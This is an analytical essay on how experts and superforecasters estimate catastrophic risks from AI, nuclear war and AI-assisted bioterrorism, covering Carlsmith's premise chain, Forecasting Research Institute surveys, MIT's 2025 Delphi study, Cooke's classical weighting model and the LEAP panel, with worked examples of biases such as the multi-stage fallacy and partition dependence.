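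The superforecasters also estimated the total risk directly, at 1%, five times the product of their medians. In separate questions, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if AGI had arrived by 2070, at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The extra 130 years may explain why this is higher, but errors also have less chance to build up across two estimates than across six.

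### How a chain comes out too low

Good Judgment's survey asked reviewers about one such error, the "multi-stage fallacy". It asked whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

Part of the fivefold gap may come from taking medians before multiplying, rather than from anyone's reasoning. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and the product of the medians is 4%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. Taking medians first more than halves the answer, even though all three people are consistent. In the actual forecasts, multiplying each person's six answers before taking the median would avoid this.

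The more serious problem is that people may not really imagine the earlier premises being true. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is dangerous, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Looked at alone, every step has a 50% chance, and five of those multiply to 3%. The right answer is

$$0.5\times0.9^5+0.5\times0.1^5\approx 29.5\%$$

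If the first step happens, that is good evidence that the world is the dangerous kind, so a forecaster should give the second step 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% is not taking into account the earlier steps they were told to assume. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with Carlsmith's premises, since an AI system that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would probably be better at evading control than the one they picture when they read the fifth premise on its own.

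People may also be reluctant to give a premise a probability close to 100%. If the right probability for each of six premises is 98%, the product is 89%, but someone who never goes above 90% gets at most 53%.

A chain also leaves out every route that doesn't pass through all its links. Carlsmith's omits people using obedient AI systems to kill one another, so his 5% isn't a total for AI risk, and he didn't present it as one. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint. Carlsmith asks whether people will avoid a catastrophe, while Eli would ask whether they will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If people reach 2070 unharmed but are still building AI systems they can't control, that counts as a success in Carlsmith's chain. Eli thinks this framing pushes Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates.

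### How a list comes out too high

The obvious remedy, listing all the routes to disaster and adding up their probabilities, can make the estimate too high. Someone who thinks of 1% as the smallest sensible answer will give ten routes 1% each, for a total of 10%, when they might have said 2% if asked about all ten together. Routes also overlap, so the same disaster can be counted twice. For example, a nuclear war started by an AI system's false warning could count as both an AI disaster and a nuclear one.

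Specialists may add to the problem by overrating the route they study. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts to suppose that a nuclear catastrophe had happened and to divide 100% among the conflicts that might have caused it. The experts who had chosen to answer questions about a particular conflict gave it these median shares:

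| Conflict | Experts who chose it | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| China and the USA | 15% | 10% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |

If a researcher had asked only the specialists on each conflict, the four shares would have added up to 83%, compared with 65% if only non-specialists had been asked. That would have left 17% for Israel and Iran and every other possible cause. The evidence for this bias is modest, because only the Korean difference is statistically significant and medians needn't add up to 100%. But making each expert divide a fixed 100% prevents any one expert's shares from adding up to more than the total risk.

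Adding up estimates for a short list of causes can still give too low a total. The 2022 tournament named only a few causes, and the superforecasters' medians for them added up to less than their median for total risk.

Metaculus splits the question in another way in its Ragnarök series. Forecasters first estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. They then assume that this has happened and estimate the chance that AI, nuclear war or some other cause was mainly responsible. A further set of questions assumes a catastrophe of one kind and asks whether it would kill nearly everyone. For AI, the calculation is

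$$P(\text{catastrophe})\times P(\text{AI}\mid\text{catastrophe})\times P(\text{near-extinction}\mid\text{AI catastrophe})$$

Each cause is assigned a share of one total, so adding another cause to the list shouldn't raise the total. But each share is a separate question that different people can answer, so the shares may not add up to 100%. The later questions also can't be scored unless the catastrophe happens.

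Forecasters also differ on the last step, from catastrophe to extinction. Hadshar cites Metaculus forecasts for 2100 of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction through AI. Together they imply a 48% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The tournament's medians implied 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Metaculus users thought a catastrophe less likely than the AI experts did, who put it at 12%, but thought it more likely that one would end in extinction.

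### Nuclear war by 2045

Forecasts of nuclear war have more history to draw on than forecasts of AI takeover, but they can vary just as widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, four million times the lowest.

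Williams and her co-authors at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked about a longer period and a larger event. Their question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year span before 2045. They surveyed the 110 experts and 41 superforecasters twice in 2024. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
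|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The superforecasters' 1% for a nuclear war that kills at least ten million people is hard to reconcile with the tournament two years earlier, in which 88 superforecasters gave 1.8% to a nuclear war by 2050 that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The lower death threshold should have produced a higher probability, and a deadline five years earlier can explain only a small part of the difference. The two groups may have contained different people, and the world had changed, though hardly in a way that made nuclear war look less likely. I would expect a single group answering both questions side by side to notice the inconsistency.

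The researchers also asked how the risk would change if certain events happened by 2030, such as a war or a new country acquiring nuclear weapons. These were the kind of cruxes that the adversarial collaboration looked for. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and said it would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. Someone with those views who put the risk at 5% would have to raise it to 11.5% after an invasion and lower it to 2.8% if none happened by 2030. Many participants didn't keep their estimates consistent in this way. Fifty of the 151 gave at least one set of answers that couldn't all be true, or that contradicted their written reasons, and the researchers dropped those answers.

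The median participant wouldn't change their forecast after a North Korean nuclear test, a summit between adversaries, an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or an accidental nuclear explosion. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their estimate after an accidental explosion, because they thought it might frighten governments into acting.

The experts' estimates for the separate steps also seem to add up to less than their total. A nuclear catastrophe before 2030 requires a weapon to explode outside a test by then. The median expert gave a deliberate explosion a 1% chance and said it would quadruple the risk of catastrophe, to 20%, which contributes 0.2 percentage points. An attack launched in the mistaken belief that the other side had fired first contributes about the same, and an accident contributes 0.05 points. Together these make at most 0.45% before 2030, which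 leaves over 4.5% for the following 15 years, a yearly risk about four times as high. Experts may really expect the world to become that much more dangerous, or the step-by-step calculation may come out too low. We can't tell which from the medians.

### Six policies, and what a treaty reveals

In the second survey, participants estimated how far six policies would reduce the risk:

| Policy | Experts: median reduction | Superforecasters: median reduction |
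|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Every nuclear-armed state reviews its risks of accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% |
| Five major nuclear powers assess AI in nuclear command and pause high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
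| Treaty to stop making material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The experts' estimates for the six policies add up to a 94% reduction in risk. If each policy instead removed its share of whatever risk the others left, the total reduction would be 65%. The experts estimated 50% for all six together, presumably because several of the policies guard against the same false alarms and misunderstandings. The superforecasters estimated 42%, slightly more than the 36% that their separate answers imply.

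The two groups agreed fairly well on the bundle's relative effect, but the median absolute reduction was 2 percentage points for experts and 0.3 for superforecasters. Participants also estimated how much giving a non-profit group $500 million would raise the chance of getting the communications network. The experts' median rose from 15% to 25%, and the superforecasters' from 10% to 18%. Counting only the minimum of 10 million deaths, the experts' medians imply a cost of about $59,000 per expected life saved, and the superforecasters' about $625,000.

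Such a calculation works only if the 25% and 15% are effects of the network itself. A conditional forecast is what someone would believe after learning that an event had happened, which often differs from the effect of the event. In an example from Williams and colleagues, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might reduce the risk by limiting the number of weapons, but news of it would also suggest that the two countries were getting on better.

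The second effect can be large even if the first is zero. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad, with a 2% risk of nuclear catastrophe if they are good and 8% if they are bad. The overall risk is 5%. Suppose also that the countries sign a treaty 60% of the time when relations are good and 10% of the time when they are bad, and that the treaty has no effect on the risk. A signature still raises the probability that relations are good from 50% to 86%, so a sensible forecaster lowers the estimate to 2.9%. Without a signature, the forecaster raises it to 6.2%. A government that read these figures as the effects of the treaty would wrongly conclude that signing cuts the risk by more than half.

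The nuclear study asked about events and policies differently. For the events in the first survey, participants reported what they would believe if they heard the event had happened, so the Taiwan figure isn't an estimate of the effect of an invasion. For the policies, the researchers told participants to count only the causal effect. Probably not everyone managed this, because a network that includes every nuclear-armed state needs North Korea to join, and it takes some effort to imagine that without also imagining a friendlier North Korea.

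### A condition that came true early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which the condition was a test result for AI. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave these answers:

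| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase. Strangely, the experts forecast more risk from a high test score (1.5%) than from the actual ability to help half of all non-experts make a virus (1.25%). They may have taken the score as a sign of many other abilities, some of them useful for pathogens worse than influenza. The difference may also just be noise.

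The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, states the condition as a result achieved in the first quarter of 2026. A participant whose estimates were 0.3% overall and 1.5% under that condition could not consistently have given the condition more than a 20% chance. Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists.

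Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the estimate for 2028 should now be about five times higher. But because AI passed the test more than five years early, the test may have been easier than the experts had believed, and passing it a weaker sign of danger. When they made the conditional forecast, they were probably imagining a model with more skills than the real one.

A later survey suggests that the fivefold rise didn't happen. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same year, after o3 had met the condition. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different samples, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone failed to raise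 their forecast as they had said they would. But a policymaker who had planned on 1.5% would have found little support for it in the later survey.

The same survey asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

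| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices wasn't statistically significant. Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that this is a single, noisy result. The pattern was the reverse for AI benchmarks, where the superforecasters had been the more surprised group.

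Because the trial assigned participants at random, it could measure what the models caused, which a virology test can't. But it measured only their effect on laboratory work, so estimating the risk of an epidemic still requires a forecast. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

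Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models that last stretch with his own chain of estimates. He considers only epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. His model has six parameters, including how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He estimates a yearly risk of 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

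These increases, by factors of about seven and six, are close to the factor of five that the institute's experts gave when asked directly. A chain of steps and a single question therefore produced much the same answer here, unlike in the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith. The agreement is weaker evidence because the institute helped to run Righetti's survey and the conditions weren't the same. His range for the higher figure, 0.15% to 13%, is also wide enough to include no increase over his starting estimate.

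## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 AI experts

The Delphi method is an older design that falls between the AI Impacts surveys, in which experts answered alone, and the 2022 tournament, in which they argued with each other. Experts fill in a questionnaire alone, a coordinator shows everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and each expert can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous and less embarrassing to change your mind. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963.

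Beard and colleagues wanted researchers on existential risk to use Delphi and similar methods more widely. The largest recent example for AI ran from September to November 2025. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, organised it with partners including the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel was answering a very different question from the tournament's participants, whose forecasts sound far less alarming.

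### Who joined the panel

The organisers defined an expert as someone with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 (20%) of them completed the survey. Most of the other 109 experts came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Panel members lived in 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked at a leading AI company.

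The participants were much closer to the subject than most of the AI Impacts respondents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may also have been more worried about AI than other experts, and that the study didn't select anyone for past forecasting accuracy.

Each expert estimated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. Specialists may overrate their own subject, as the nuclear experts seemed to when they divided up the causes of a nuclear catastrophe. In this study, though, overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts could name the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th in severity as estimated by those who claimed to know about it.

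### Three rounds

In the first round, experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In the second and third, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymized comments from other experts, and could revise their own answers. A language model summarized the comments, and experts could also open the originals. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The main results report the panel's final answers but not how much they had changed. That is a serious gap in a Delphi study, because feedback distinguishes it from an ordinary survey. Experts may also have had little chance to revise their probabilities. The paper's supplement shows sample feedback on severity from the third round only, while its sample feedback on who is vulnerable to each risk covers the second and third. The form was also pre-filled with experts' earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged was easiest.

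The written comments show that some experts revised their answers, though not always towards the group. One raised several vulnerability ratings despite noticing that most of the panel had given low ones. Another assigned more responsibility to governments and regulators after further thought. A third kept their original estimates of harm from overreliance. These comments are a selection, so they can't show which reaction was most common.

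Even if we knew how much the experts' answers converged, the convergence would be hard to interpret. People may move together because someone has pointed out a fact they had missed, or because they feel uncomfortable far from the median. Participants in a Delphi study can't see who holds an opinion, but they can still see how many people hold it. Saeri and colleagues' formal test of consensus for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. They set no such test for severity, on which experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes.

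### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which are in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
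| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

An outcome could also be catastrophic because of damage to things like infrastructure, the environment, democracy or privacy, so a total surveillance state would count even if nobody died.

Experts did this twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make sensible, cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). The organisers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

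| Risk | People who rated it | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 17% | 9% |

These are mean probabilities. With mitigations, five risks were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

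These figures are estimates for catastrophes far smaller than extinction, and an expert could be certain that one will happen and still think extinction impossible. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe was about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

Some panelists seem to have been nearly in that position. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and in one comment a panelist argues that AI-assisted scams have already passed that rate. In another, a panelist says the same of cyberattacks. In a third, a panelist points out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe by this definition, even in a future that was good for most people.

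According to MIT FutureTech, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a given risk over five years, which could mean a single disaster or the total of many small losses. After a trial, the organisers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were costing more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale between the two figures, and one expert asked where to put a loss that fell there.

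Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is weak support, because an estimate of 20% is within a factor of ten of everything from 2% to 100%. The Metaculus question they cite also uses different thresholds from their own. It asks about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for losses. They also note that the tournament's estimates for 2030, which were for a far higher death toll, were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

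It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks into one large number. If each had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%$$

But the risks overlap heavily. A single AI-assisted attack on power grids could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security flaws. If the same few disasters accounted for all the risks, the total could be as low as 22%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked the experts for that probability.

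Even the ranking of risks depends on how the severity levels are scored. The study's list of the five most severe risks uses a weighted average in which negligible harm counts as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which shares of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the five levels average to 2.55. On this measure, certain substantial harm scores 3, and so does a 50% chance each of negligible and catastrophic harm. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, while AI pursuing its own goals did not, despite a 17% chance. For someone interested mainly in the worst outcomes, the probability of catastrophic harm is more useful than the average.

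### Did a few high answers raise the means?

A few very high answers may have raised the study's means a lot, and the published results include no medians for the catastrophic level to compare them with. The confidence intervals still give an estimate of how much the answers varied. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval around the mean runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. With 84 people answering, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. The same calculation gives 29 points for concentration of power, where the mean was 18%, and 20 points for false information, where it was 12.8%.

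Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread this large usually means that many people gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. If the answers on weapons followed a beta distribution, a standard curve for percentages, with this mean and spread, the median would be about 5%. The real answers were probably lumpier than a smooth curve, so the true median could well be different, but the 21% mean is unlikely to describe the typical expert's answer.

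The objection therefore looks sound, at least for these three risks. That doesn't make the mean wrong, because the minority may know something the others don't. But the minority would raise the mean just as much if they were only counting today's cybercrime losses, and the summary figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Did the five levels push answers towards 20%?

People who divide 100% among several categories tend to start from an equal share for each and adjust too little. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the researcher divides the possibilities. With five levels, an expert who had no idea which was most likely would put 20% on each, including catastrophe.

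The objection about partition dependence applies only if experts spread their belief over the five levels. According to the paper and MIT FutureTech's description of the question, participants did so by distributing 100 points, so partition dependence is a real possibility. However, a page of MIT's website, *Delphi findings*, describes the results as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", which would mean that each person picked one level.

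The effect could be large. Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance, but gives that belief only half the weight in their answer and the equal split the other half. They would report

$$0.5\times 2\%+0.5\times 20\%=11\%$$

which is enough to put a risk over the study's 10% line. If the organisers had split the top level in two, at 100 million deaths for instance, there would have been six levels and two of them would have been catastrophic. The equal split would then have given catastrophe 33%, and the same person would have reported a total of 17.7%. Nothing about the risk would have changed.

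The narrow range of the results fits this account. With mitigations, the highest estimated chance of catastrophe was 12% and the lowest was at least 5%. It is surprising that estimates for risks as different as AI-enabled weapons and exposure to toxic content all fall within a factor of two and a half. A shared pull towards 20% would narrow the range, although the broad definition of catastrophe might do so too.

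Other evidence suggests that the pull toward an equal split was limited. If most experts had stayed close to one, their answers would have been similar, but the standard deviation was 29 points. An equal split would also give an average severity of 3, whereas false information scored 3.44 with less than 20% on catastrophe, so experts must have put extra weight on the middle and upper levels. Some experts explained their figures in comments, including one who put 70% on substantial harm from discrimination, 30% on severe harm and nothing on the other three levels.

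The two objections partly conflict, because to the extent that a few answers of 80% or 90% produced a mean of 21%, partition dependence did not produce it by pulling everyone towards 20%. For the risks with published intervals, high answers from a minority seem to have had more influence. Partition dependence may matter more for the risks near the bottom of the list, where a specialist who thought catastrophe almost impossible might still have put a few points in the last box.

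Dividing probability equally among the options lowers high answers and raises low ones, which may be why the five-outcome question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a lower mean than the direct questions. A future Delphi study could measure the effect by randomly giving half the panel a scale with two catastrophic levels. If that half put a larger total probability on catastrophe, the difference would be due to the scale.

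### Weighting experts by their record

In the MIT study, everyone who rated a risk counted equally towards its mean. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts answer these alongside the real questions. For each seed question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

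Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Half of the answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one in ten should have. The model measures the mismatch with

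$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values in each row and *p* is the share expected. This comes to 0.9 for A and 10.6 for B. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts these into calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.014. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

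Calibration alone would reward people who gave uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies the calibration score by an information score that is higher for narrow ranges. If A scores 1 for information and B scores 2, their weights are 0.83 and 0.028, or 97% and 3% of the total. B's narrower ranges increase B's weight, but not enough to make up for being wrong so often.

Suppose A thinks some disaster has a 2% chance and B thinks it has a 20% chance. An equal average gives 11%, while the weighted average gives 2.6%. If B had done well on the test and A badly, the weighted average would have been about 19%. Analysts can also ignore anyone below a minimum calibration score, which here would leave A's 2% as the group's answer.

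The IDEA protocol, named after its steps of investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is closer to Delphi. Experts research the question and make a private first estimate, including a lowest and a highest plausible value. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, to share evidence and clarify the wording rather than to reach agreement. Afterwards they make a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the results. In the MIT study, such a discussion could have settled whether five years of ordinary fraud counted as a catastrophe, since the written comments evidently did not settle it. Analysts usually weight the experts equally in IDEA, but they can use Cooke's weights instead.

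### Why there are few good test questions for extinction

Cooke's model works best when the seed questions resemble the real one. An engineer who estimates failure rates well for existing valves will probably do so for a new valve. There are no past cases of human extinction, and the nearest measurable quantities, such as yearly losses to cybercrime or next year's score on an AI test, are very different from it. Seed questions about these quantities test what people know about AI today, and perhaps how honest they are about the limits of their knowledge.

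The tournament's resolved questions give an idea of what weighting might achieve. If *w* is an expert's weight and *x* their forecast, then

$$\text{weighted mean}=\text{ordinary mean}+\frac{\text{covariance of }w\text{ and }x}{\text{mean of }w}$$

so weights change the result only if the better-scoring experts give higher or lower forecasts than the rest. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. Weighting people by that accuracy would therefore have left the mean about where it was, apart from some extra noise because fewer people would have counted.

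Seed questions would be much easier to find for nearer and more ordinary harms. An organiser could ask the panel in September to predict AI results or fraud losses due to be published by November, then weight the final answers by how accurate each person had been. The predictions would at least show which of the people who gave a 90% chance of catastrophe had a sound grasp of current events.

### A shortage of people to ask

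Every method in this tradition assumes there are enough qualified experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how to estimate the danger from AI-assisted attacks and loss of control. Participants thought experts in the relevant field gave the most valid estimates but were scarce. They thought a meaningful answer also required a good enough understanding of AI development, and people with both kinds of knowledge were scarcer still.

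A virologist may know exactly how hard it is to grow a virus but not what a language model can explain to a beginner, and an AI researcher may understand the model but not the virology. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage of people with both kinds of expertise to ease as practical knowledge of AI spreads. For now, some participants suggested using skilled generalist forecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that generalists could judge technical questions such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

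More experts wouldn't solve the whole problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because tests of AI systems don't measure what risk models require, such as how an attacker would use an AI system against defenders who adapt. Without such data, experts struggle to give informed answers, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check those answers against. The workshop's participants favoured partial checks, such as testing whether a risk model's conclusions still hold when its assumptions change slightly.

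Because there are few experts, separate studies are also less independent than they look. Four of the eleven people who wrote the workshop report also helped write the Delphi study, which has 188 authors. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, many of those 188 also served on the panel. If a second Delphi study reached similar figures, a reader would need to check how many of the same people had answered both.

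## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey or tournament records what people believed during one period. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six questions about once a month. It should continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three surveys. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger had pointed to a precedent in economics, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

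Most of the panel's questions are about matters such as electricity use, drug discovery and jobs, but the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. The median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given a similar event a 12% chance.

### Who joined

The organisers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They added names recommended by people they had invited and names from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in industry and 68 economists. The surveys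 also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies.

The organisers' full list for the four groups had 4,013 names, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey, with a rate of 3.5% among industry staff. By contrast, the organisers invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part.

The experts who joined also differed from those who were invited. About 28% had links to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. The definition of such links is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Only 8% of those who joined worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees.

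Murphy and colleagues correct for this with weights. To reduce a group from 28% of the panel to 14%, for example, an analyst can count each member as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. They match several characteristics at once, including age, experience and continent. The weights hardly changed the results of the first three surveys, but those surveys didn't ask about catastrophes, where people linked to effective altruism seem most likely to differ from their colleagues. Weights also can't correct for anything the organisers didn't record, such as how worried people already were before they were invited.

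### Money and written reasons

Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. They can also win prizes for accuracy, which is measured with proper scoring rules, including the Brier score for probabilities. For questions that will not be resolved in time to score, Murphy and colleagues planned to try rewarding participants for predicting other people's answers, but they did not do this in the first three surveys.

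Each question comes with detailed rules for deciding the answer. In the ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

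Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations, using criteria that the institute keeps secret. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words in the first three surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Both times are far shorter than the dozens of hours people spent on the tournament, and panellists don't debate in teams.

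Participants' written answers can shape later surveys. The first survey asked them to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. The second listed seven common answers, such as made-up facts and poor long-term memory, and asked what share of the experts would still call each one serious at the end of 2030.

### Asking the same people twice

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, in which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares both sets of answers from 264 experts and superforecasters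 who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some of the rise in the AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment, from 5% to 10%, could have come from a change in who replied. That can't explain the panel's shift, because the same people answered each time. Their matched answers also show that about 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. These larger moves nearly cancel out, so the average rose only slightly.

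Some of those people had presumably changed their minds, while others may have answered the same question differently only because it was a different day. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a panel like this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. To do that well, the institute would need to repeat a few questions within a week or two, before much news has arrived, and measure how much the answers change.

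Dropouts weaken any panel. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, but only 4% between the second and the third. If the people least interested in AI leave first, the panel's average will drift even if no one changes their mind. Comparing the same people's answers across surveys describes only those who stayed.

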